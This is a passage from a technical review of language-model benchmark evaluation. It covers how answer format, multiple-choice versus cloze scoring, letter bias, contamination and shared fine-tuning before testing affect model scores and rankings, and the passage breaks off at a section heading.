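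Neither sampling alone nor a lack of mathematical ability is likely to explain the zero-shot gap, which nearly disappeared when the prompt included examples. In the zero-shot test, the tuned Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, beat the tuned Kimi-K2, the largest at a trillion parameters, by 17 points. With eight examples to show what an answer looks like, Kimi-K2 won by 10. The zero-shot ranking probably has more to do with how the larger models handled the JSON request than with maths, but this is a guess because the published scores do not separate invalid answers from wrong ones.

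Scores also depended on the grading program. On Math-500, a harder set of 500 problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version under one grader but only 0.8 points higher under another. Munjal and colleagues found that one grader rejected a correct "1/4" because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and that both rejected a bare "C" where the answer key had "(C)". Some gaps stayed large under both graders. The tuned Llama 3 3B beat its base version on Math-500 by 38 points under the first grader and 31 under the second.

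Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually scored higher on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. But two different 3B base models have identical reported scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error, so those results deserve less weight.

### Format and accuracy in current models

Some current models still lose many points to layout. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 tasks from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The scoring program compares answers by position, so one extra line can cause a whole list to be marked wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 got 52.8% exact matches before the researchers cleaned up the layout of its answers and 68.1% after. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 37.3% to 45.0% and overtook GPT-5.6 Sol,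 which stayed at 43.1%. This resembles T0's reversal, but each task is worth about 7 points, so the new order may depend on a single task.

Layout hardly matters in *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Of the 11,671 failed answers it classifies, only six had the right content in the wrong layout, while 83% contained a wrong judgment. The remaining failures include answers that were cut off or unreadable, so format in a broader sense may have caused more than six.

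Requiring a particular format can also make the answers themselves worse. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked four models to solve 100 hard maths problems in ordinary prose or in a detailed JSON structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. GPT-4o-mini fell by 28 points even when it had enough space. When the models could reason freely before filling in the JSON, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini recovered at least four fifths of the loss.

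When Fan's program could not read the JSON, it took the last number in the text, so it found an answer in every response. All the lost points would therefore count as lower accuracy among valid answers, and a reader could mistake them for a lack of mathematical ability. The JSON request changed GSM8K scores by at most 4 points, so JSON alone is unlikely to lower a strong model's score on those problems by 30 points. The zero-shot gap that Munjal and colleagues found needs further explanation.

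Constrained decoding cannot repair a loss that occurs as soon as the prompt asks for a structure. In *The Format Tax* (2026), accuracy was 61.5% when models could answer freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a structure. Adding constrained decoding raised the share of answers in the requested structure from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell to 55.7%. The scoring must already have accepted some correct answers in the wrong structure, because accuracy without the constraint was higher than the share of valid answers. T0, by contrast, gained from constrained decoding because its scorer had rejected everything except an exact label.

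Two other recent studies help separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effect of the test's format. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away. It used cloze scoring for the place where the owner would look, so no model had to answer in a set format. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning made no significant difference, and the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B shared the top score of 74.5%. The format argument predicts this, since a test without an answer format leaves little for tuning to improve. However, the test has only 12 basic scenarios, and instruction tuning doesn't train models to complete stories.

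The other study supports the opposite view. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts, such as the songs by one artist that earned a certain nomination, and scored content and layout separately. The content score for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B rose from 8.6% in the base version to 13.4% in the tuned version, even though only the base version had solved examples in its prompt. The share of correctly laid-out lists barely changed, from 52.0% to 51.7%. Better layout therefore cannot easily explain the higher content score, but the tuned model may not know more facts either. It gave too few items in 20% of its answers, compared with 10% for the base model. Because the score penalizes false items as well as missing ones, a model can score higher by leaving out items it is unsure of.

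## The same questions asked in two formats across 56 models

A base model can learn to use labelled options during pretraining, as the OLMo scores on MMLU showed. If one developer's pretraining data teaches this skill and another's does not, two base models with the same knowledge will get different scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They asked every model some questions in both formats.

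### Preparing for a test without seeing its questions

The paper defines training on the test task broadly, as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 mixed instruction data into pretraining, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the pretraining data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores of different mixes, which can favour text that resembles the tests even if nobody adds it on purpose.

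Contamination, by contrast, helps a model only on the test questions it has seen, while practising the task should also help it on questions written after it was trained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude broke no rules but were better prepared for the conditions.

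Some training both exposes a model to test questions and gives it practice that may help on others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) fine-tunes a model on copies or rewordings of half a benchmark's questions, then tests it on both halves. Any gain on the unseen half comes from practice. The paper calls this gain "shallow generalization" if it does not extend to related benchmarks.

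### Newer and older models at equal compute

Newer models often have more pretraining behind them, so a fair comparison has to hold its amount constant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the compute *C*, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, with 2 trillion tokens, that gives about 8.4 × 10²². They then fitted this equation to the scores:

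$$A = \alpha \cdot \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

- *A* is the model's accuracy.
- *r* is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- *c* is a threshold on the scale of log *C*. Below it the first term is zero, so extra compute does not help.
- *α* is the gain from each further unit of log *C* above the threshold.
- *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
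- *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose *α* is 0.20 and *c* is 22, using base-10 logarithms. An older model with 10²³ operations would then score 0.25 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.45, or 45%, on MMLU. If *θ* is 0.07, a newer model with the same compute would score 52%.

They chose November 2023 because that is around when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference to the conclusions.

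At equal compute, newer models scored 7.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same fine-tuning and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Both leads shrank to about half a point, and neither remaining lead was statistically significant. The older models gained the most from the fine-tuning, and many of them had started at chance.

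They also created such a gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models with a single pass through the same data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and the gap disappeared when both groups received further fine-tuning. Each copy had the same pretraining as its original, so training on the task is enough to produce a lead as large as that of the newer models. This training could have taught the format, the subject matter or both.

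### Changing only the format

To separate these possibilities, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU by both cloze and multiple choice. A popular leaderboard run by Hugging Face had used cloze for the first two and multiple choice for MMLU. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after the same fine-tuning |
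|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column before fine-tuning are statistically significant. Newer models led older ones on all three benchmarks when the questions had labelled options, but on none without them. The leaderboard's usual methods had made newer models seem to have learned more academic facts but no more common sense. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

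A check on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, supports this. Fine-tuning on mostly four-option questions helped older models catch up much more when the test also had four options. It reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4 on the original questions, and from 4.9 to 1.6 when the researchers removed six wrong options from each.

### Why memorised questions are an unlikely cause

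A model that had memorised a HellaSwag question with its correct ending would give the text of that ending a high probability, and so would also do better under cloze scoring, but the newer models did not. The fine-tuning results also count against memorisation, because the older models caught up after training on data from other benchmarks, which could not have given them the test answers.

The pattern was similar on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Hugging Face had picked these benchmarks partly because it thought models were unlikely to have seen them, since access to GPQA is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR, and the same multiple-choice fine-tuning reduced these leads to 0.2 and zero.

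The format test could still miss one kind of memorisation. A model trained on a web page that gives a question, its lettered options and the answer key could learn that the answer is "B" without assigning a higher probability to the text of option B, which would raise only its multiple-choice score. The risk is greater for MMLU, which normally has lettered options, than for HellaSwag, which the researchers had to convert to that format. Balepur and colleagues looked for memorised letters on both benchmarks and found hardly any, although they tested only four models.

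These results apply to models released up to mid-2024, and contamination may be worse now. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of recent base models. In one example, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked for but the task instructions did not mention. Someone would have to repeat the format comparison on current models to know whether practice still matters more than memorisation.

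### Cloze scoring can hide differences in knowledge

The argument also assumes that cloze scoring would reveal a difference in knowledge if there were one. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) showed that this depends on the benchmark, using 22 models and no solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.8% | 34.4% |
| PIQA | 78.0% | 60.3% |
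| WinoGrande | 65.6% | 58.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 77.8% |
| MMLU | 40.1% | 63.6% |

Cloze scoring suits questions whose answers continue a sentence, but it works badly for a question such as "Which of the following is a renewable resource?", because the prompt doesn't list the options.

On MMLU, these models beat guessing by about 15 points under cloze scoring and 39 under multiple choice. If cloze scoring shrinks every difference between models in that proportion, a real 7-point gap in knowledge would appear as about 2.7 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured 0.8, which is close enough to 2.7 that the MMLU result is weak evidence by itself. On ARC-Challenge, the same calculation reduces a 12-point gap to nearly 4 points, but they measured 0.1.

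The HellaSwag result avoids this problem because models do much better on HellaSwag under cloze scoring. If newer models were better at judging how a scene continues, cloze scoring should have shown it. HellaSwag is therefore the study's best evidence that the gap came from multiple-choice skill. It is also the only commonsense benchmark in the format comparison.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick a format for each question. It raised the WinoGrande score of Qwen3 0.6B by 28 points over the better single format, which they take as a sign of hidden ability. But the classifier's input, as they describe it, includes the index of the answer. The classifier could therefore raise the score just by choosing multiple choice whenever the correct option has the label the model tends to pick.

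A model's knowledge itself may also depend on the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, through the training of OLMo 3 7B. They tested each fact in six forms, including sentence completion and multiple choice. If the model stored each fact in one place, once it could retrieve a fact in one form, it should have been able to retrieve it in any other form it had learned to handle. In 48% of the 1,031 cases they could test, it did not retrieve the fact in the other form by the expected point in training.

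This is partly unsurprising, because picking Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing the name. But Elhelo and colleagues also found small groups of parameters in other models that mattered for one fact asked in one form. Removing such a group from OLMo 2 7B cut accuracy on that fact in that form by 29% to 89% but barely affected accuracy on the same fact in other forms. Practice on multiple-choice questions might therefore make some facts available only when the options are listed. The newer models' advantage would then be more than skill with labels, but it would still not carry over to other ways of asking. The study covered only facts that link two names, so it is unknown whether the same is true of common sense.

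### How a model gets from an option to its label

The format argument assumes that a model can select the right option and still output the wrong label. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found signs of these two steps, selecting an option and producing its label, in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The study used probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a model from its internal activations. On easy ARC questions, a probe could identify the model's choice immediately after the last option, before the request for an answer.

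Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters but left the options in the same order. At that early point, the activations still revealed the position of the chosen option, but its new letter became readable only just before the model had to write it. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and then find its letter.

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Editing the activations the probe relied on had almost no effect at the early point but a large effect at the last token before the answer. The two models are also small and already instruction-tuned, so the results do not show how base models acquire the second step.

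Some of a model's errors come from preferring particular letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured this with 41 models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once under every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changed. The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fell across the letters. Multiplying the two gives the overall unevenness of the model's letter choices:

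$$\text{overall unevenness} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}.$$

A model that always answers A has a flip rate of 100% and gets exactly 25% of four-option questions right. On benchmarks with at least four options, putting every correct answer under the most favourable letter instead of the least favourable one raised a model's accuracy by 16.7 points on average. For 15.4% of pairs of models, which one scored higher depended on the rotation.

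However, correcting for the letter preference raised average accuracy by only half a point. The correction helps when the right answer has an unpopular letter and hurts when it has a popular one, so the effects largely cancel out. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain gaps of 7 to 12 points between models like these. But all 41 models date from 2024 or later, and older models that scored near chance may have gained more from the correction. More accurate models flipped less often, and flips were most common when a model's top two options had similar probabilities. Much of the sensitivity to order may therefore reflect uncertainty about the answer.

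The effect of answer position is smaller in large recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved every correct MMLU answer to A, then to B, C and D. With no solved examples in the prompt, accuracy varied by 15.3 points across the four positions for Qwen3 1.7B and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With five examples, the figures were 56.9 and 2.2. Asking Qwen3 1.7B to think step by step, without examples, reduced its variation to 5.1 points. GPT-5.2 still varied by 20.8 points on the Chinese version of the test, even with step-by-step reasoning. To avoid letters, *ABCD* (2026) proposes marking every option with a dash and asking the model to write out the full text of its choice.

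### Rankings, progress and sudden abilities

If models have had unequal practice, their rankings partly reflect that practice. After all 56 models received the same fine-tuning, their MMLU rankings changed by an average of 4.8 places, and one model moved 16 places. On GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report an average change of 7.7 places and a maximum of 21. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored near chance. Afterwards, all three families followed almost the same curve of score against compute.

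They suggest a similar explanation for some claims about pretraining data quality. Researchers often call a dataset better if models trained on it score higher, but the dataset may just contain more text that resembles the tests. For example, the makers of DCLM-Baseline, a leading pretraining dataset, used a popular post-training dataset as a reference when choosing which web text to keep.

To measure progress, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score that any model had reached at each level of compute. They drew one curve for models trained before November 2023 and another for all models, then measured the area between them. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the area shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. The measure covers only improvement per unit of pretraining compute, so it does not count the benefit of reaching the same score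 with a smaller model. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which needed similar pretraining compute but costs far more to run.

The study also bears on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which researchers call emergent. On MMLU, models trained with little compute score near chance, and scores rise quickly once compute passes the threshold *c* in the equation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on more and more multiple-choice questions and re-estimated *c* at each stage. The last column shows how closely accuracy followed a straight line against log *C*, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

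| Multiple-choice examples | Threshold (operations) | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, which let much smaller models score above chance. ARC and HellaSwag scores rose smoothly under cloze scoring, but jumped between 10²² and 10²³ training operations when the questions had labelled options. The jump therefore seems to reflect mostly the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. This range fits well with the OLMo 7B model whose MMLU score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens, or roughly 1.7 × 10²² operations.

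Other researchers have attributed such jumps to the use of accuracy as the metric, which gives no credit for a near miss. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The jump remained, so the choice of metric cannot fully explain it.

The table also shows that models kept improving for tens of thousands of examples. They should need far fewer just to learn that an answer is a letter from A to D, since T5 learned to give valid labels from 756 examples. The longer training may teach them to compare options, connect each option with its label or notice clues in the wrong answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore measured a broader skill than using the answer format, and calling the whole gap a format effect overstates the result.

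### The weaker evidence from maths

GSM8K is weaker evidence for the format argument. Its questions have no answer options, so the researchers could not test them in two formats. The argument therefore depends on older models having caught up after fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning made three passes over about 600,000 maths problems and 200 million tokens, so the models could have learned either maths or how to set out a solution.

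The MMLU fine-tuning data was much smaller, at about 30 million tokens, and could hardly have taught the models much of the law, medicine and other subjects that MMLU covers. The threshold also fell more slowly on GSM8K, reaching 1.3 × 10²¹ operations only after 320,000 examples, whereas on MMLU it fell slightly further after 16,000. The difference makes sense if the models were learning mathematical content, though the format of long solutions may also be more complicated to learn.

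The GSM8K comparison is also less precise. In a second analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' lead came from anything other than training on the task. The estimate was −0.4 points for MMLU (standard error 0.9) and zero for GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Newer models could therefore have a separate advantage of up to about 6 points on GSM8K that the study would not detect. The claim that practice explains most of the GSM8K gap still stands. But training on the test task includes learning maths from maths problems, so the result cannot show how much of the practice was about format.

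### Instruction-tuned models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. At equal pretraining compute, newer models scored 6.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly smaller than those among base models. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the gaps shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 points. Instruction tuning had therefore not prepared the models equally. The researchers suggest that developers in early 2023 tuned chat models mainly to please users, while later developers also aimed for higher benchmark scores.

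They did not compare the formats for these 36 models, so the evidence about multiple-choice skill comes only from base models. That evidence still matters when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. If the pretraining data included instruction data, as it did for Qwen 1.5, the base model has already had some of the training that instruction tuning would otherwise provide. Its score may rise very little after tuning, even if training on the task accounts for a large part of both scores.

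## Giving every model the same training before the test

On a handful of benchmarks, newer models lost almost all of their lead over older ones when every model received the same fine-tuning. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this approach to 24 benchmarks to find out whether it would make the benchmarks rank models more similarly. They call the method train-before-test and contrast it with direct evaluation, which tests each model as released.

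The researchers used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, 37 of them base models and 24 instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned every model separately on each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained with LoRA for five passes through the data and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They then tested every model with no solved examples in the prompt.

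The choice of benchmarks depended partly on how well the fine-tuning worked. Zhang and colleagues dropped five, including SWAG, because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them. They dropped a sixth because its ranking of the models conflicted with the rankings from nearly all the other benchmarks. The remaining 24 may therefore be a little more consistent with each other than benchmarks in general.

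### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose HellaSwag ranks four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and WinoGrande ranks them A, C, D, B. Four models make six pairs. Both rankings place A above the other three models and C above D, but they order B and C differently, as well as B and D. Four pairs are therefore in the same order and two are not, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Like Spearman's correlation, tau runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

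### How much the agreement rose

The average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks compared | Direct evaluation | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 with each other | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Commonsense with each other | 0.68 | 0.76 |
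| Maths with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Commonsense with question answering | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Commonsense with maths | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Agreement among the four commonsense benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA) rose by only 0.08, a third of the average rise, because it was already fairly high. Whatever distorts the rankings under direct evaluation seems to affect these four less than most other benchmarks.

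After the training, the commonsense benchmarks agreed better with the question-answering group, which includes ARC and BoolQ, than with each other. Agreement fell for only two pairs, both involving Social IQA. Its tau with CommonsenseQA dropped from 0.72 to 0.59, and with MathQA, a set of maths word problems, from 0.74 to 0.67. CommonsenseQA ended up agreeing best with MathQA, at 0.85, and reached at most 0.72 with any other commonsense benchmark. If the four commonsense tests measured a distinct ability that unequal practice had obscured, equal practice should have brought them closer to each other than to a maths test.

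Zhang and colleagues also ran direct evaluation with five solved examples in the prompt, which raised the average tau to 0.61. This gain is a little over a third of the gain from training, and it is probably mostly a format effect, because five examples show a model what an answer looks like but can teach it hardly any content. The rest could also come from format, if weaker models need more than five examples, or from what the models learned from thousands of correct answers.

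### One factor behind most of the scores

Zhang and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the whole table of 61 models and 24 scores. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the next, and so on. The first component explained 70% of the variance under direct evaluation and 86% after the training, while the second component's share fell from 13% to 7%.

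Zhang and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning had created this uniformity by measuring how well each model predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning, using documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For base models, the ranking by text prediction had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. Predicting text involves no questions, options or labels, so the base models must have differed before fine-tuning in some way that mattered to their later scores.

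Much of that difference comes from model size. The first component rises with pretraining compute, and larger models predict text better and score higher on tests. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size or from one family, the agreement was often much lower.

| Models compared | Direct evaluation | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.56 |
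| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |

At a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of similar size because size is the main thing that separates the models. But people often choose between models of the same size, and even after the same training, the rankings of those models depend heavily on the benchmark.

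### Hidden ability or erased differences

One reading of these results favours the format argument. On this reading, models have a single general ability, which unequal practice with different test formats had hidden and equal practice revealed. The text-prediction result supports this, as does the rise in agreement with only five examples.

On another reading, the fine-tuning erased differences that matter. A model that can solve a maths problem today is more useful to most people than one that could do so after training on 50,000 similar problems. If both score the same after that training, the test no longer measures a difference its users care about. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, lead author Zhang (2026) accepts part of this. Zhang compares direct evaluation to an exam on material that some students happen to have covered in earlier courses, and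 says that shared training instead tests which model learns best from the same starting point, which is a different property from how much each model already knew.

These results don't show which of the two explanations is right, because the models learned format and content together during fine-tuning. A more informative experiment would add a condition in which every model practised the format on questions from unrelated subjects. If agreement rose nearly as much as it did after the original fine-tuning, unequal format practice would be the better explanation.

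The eight Pythia models all had the same pretraining data, so unequal practice cannot explain why the benchmarks ranked them so inconsistently before fine-tuning. More likely, many of them were close to guessing, so their order was mostly luck. Once fine-tuning lifted them above chance, the larger ones usually scored higher. Rising above chance probably also explains some of the increase in agreement between benchmarks across all 61 models. It is still unclear whether the weak models were guessing because they could not use the format or because they did not know the answers.

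In the first version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) wrote that the main factor could be scale, general capability or something else. In the later version, they call it "model potential", a term that doesn't explain what the factor is.

### Instruction-tuned models

For instruction-tuned models, how well a model predicted text before fine-tuning was a much poorer guide to its later benchmark scores, with an average tau of 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The best evidence that the shared ranking reflects something in the models before fine-tuning is therefore weaker for instruction-tuned models, whose scores people quote most often.

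The paper also lists every model's position on the main factor after the training. The study includes the base version of all 24 instruction-tuned models, and the base version ranked higher in 17 of the 24 pairs. That split could be chance, but it is no evidence that instruction tuning improved what the models could reach.

On NQ-Open, a test of short factual answers, the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model can rank far apart before they are given the same training. Under direct evaluation, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and the instruction-tuned version 24th. After the same training, they ranked 3rd and 4th. The two versions of Gemma 2 9B went from 1st and 17th to 1st and 2nd. The instruction-tuned versions can hardly have relearned so many forgotten facts from a training set about other questions. They more likely gave answers in a form that the test did not accept,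 such as a full sentence. Instruction tuning had taught them the wrong format for the test, so their direct scores understated what they knew.

### Potential and readiness for use

Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that identical training erases differences between models by distinguishing a model's potential from its readiness for use. Potential is the score a model can reach after the same task-specific training as other models. It matters to developers choosing a base model to adapt or deciding which version from a pretraining run to keep. Readiness for use is how well a model does as released, and direct evaluation is still the way to measure it. In the 2025 version, they made the stronger claim that direct scores were irrelevant because practitioners usually specialize a model anyway. The later position is easier to defend because many people use chat models as released.

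The distinction between readiness and potential also limits what the method can show about format. Suppose instruction tuning raises a model's HellaSwag score by 10 points, and the gap between the tuned and base versions disappears once both have trained on HellaSwag. Instruction tuning then made the model readier for the test, but the base model already had the potential to score as well. The base model may have learned more than the format from the HellaSwag training set, so the result would not show that the 10-point gain came from learning the format.

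Some of the same researchers have a further reason to prefer shared training, which concerns developers' incentives. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a leaderboard as a game. Developer *i* has a model of underlying quality *θ* and chooses an amount of extra preparation *e* for the test, while the evaluator gives every model a fixed amount of training *Δ*. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of preparing:

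$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(v_i)} - c(e_i), \qquad v_i = v(\theta_i,\ \Delta + e_i).$$

They prove that without shared training (*Δ* = 0), the game generally has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of choices that every developer would be content to keep. A developer can overtake a close rival by preparing a little more, which gives the rival a reason to respond. With enough shared training, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer prepares any further and the models rank by quality.

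The result depends on diminishing returns from training. In a case study of one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. However, the proof assumes that a model has a fixed quality independent of its preparation, so it cannot be evidence that such a quality exists.

### Doing without a training set

Train-before-test needs a suitable training set, but many recent benchmarks include only test questions. It also needs permission to fine-tune the models, which some commercial developers do not readily give. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers for this, but it still means the method cannot rank many of the best-known models.

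Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, remove most of the need for training data. They first train a model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches the basic format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times, and they reward the answers that match the most common one, so this stage needs no answer key.

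This raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. It was also less sensitive to the choice of training data than ordinary fine-tuning. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Changing the single example in their own method moved accuracy by less than one point. Giving every model the same training can therefore still be unfair, because the choice of data can favour one model over another.

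Wang and Heckel then compared a 7-billion-parameter base model for maths with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions led by 27 points on average in published scores, but the gap nearly disappeared after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same training. The base model had seen one correct answer, so most of its gain must have come from abilities it already had. This training is closer to pure elicitation than fine-tuning on thousands of solved examples is. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Its developers seem to have added abilities that the base model could not gain by practising alone.

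Majority voting can fail badly if a model starts out too weak. On a set of hospital cases, a small model that skipped the single-example stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because unanimous answers always earn the reward. The method also does not suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct answers may look different.

### A format that fine-tuning did not overcome

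Fine-tuning a model in one format does not put an upper limit on what it could do in another, even with good data and full access to the model. In a chess experiment that illustrates this, researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, unfinished games and asked for the next move. They took the positions from about 6,800 games, mostly between people, and counted how often the model proposed an illegal move.

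Some prompts gave the whole game so far in a single block of standard chess notation, while others split it into separate chat messages, one for each move. Both forms contain the same information, and a human player could switch between them with little trouble. Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% to just over 25% among the prompts that reliably produced a chess move.

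The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each kind of prompt. The wording of the single-block prompts no longer mattered much, and the five copies trained on them mostly chose the same moves. The copies trained on separate messages still made clearly more illegal moves. They also agreed with the five single-block copies less often than the model before fine-tuning did when it received a single block. An evaluator who had tried only separate messages would have underestimated how well the model could play chess, and would have been more confident in that estimate after fine-tuning than before.

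GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting, played legally more consistently than any of the fine-tuned copies. Without fine-tuning, and with the game formatted like a tournament record, it made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. Because both the model and the format differed, this comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to format.

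The experiment covers one task and one old model, which had probably been trained on a vast number of games in the standard notation and few in any other. More data, better training settings or updating all of the model's weights might have closed the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a particular fine-tuning run can miss an ability, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning in general must miss it.

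As a precaution against this problem, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each instruction-tuned model with and without the chat layout used in its instruction tuning, and kept whichever version did better on the validation questions. They did not compare question formats in this way. Cloze and multiple-choice scoring can give very different results for the same model, so a model's measured "potential" on a commonsense benchmark may still apply to only one format.

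## Maths training in which much of the gain came from format

Maths problems with one numerical answer allow a cleaner test of the format argument, because researchers can reward a model only for the form of its answer and measure how much its score rises. Several groups did this in 2025. Others fine-tuned models on worked solutions they had deliberately damaged. Most of these groups used Qwen2.5 models, whose pretraining data probably included some of the test questions, so their results are harder to interpret.

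### How a program rewards a correct answer

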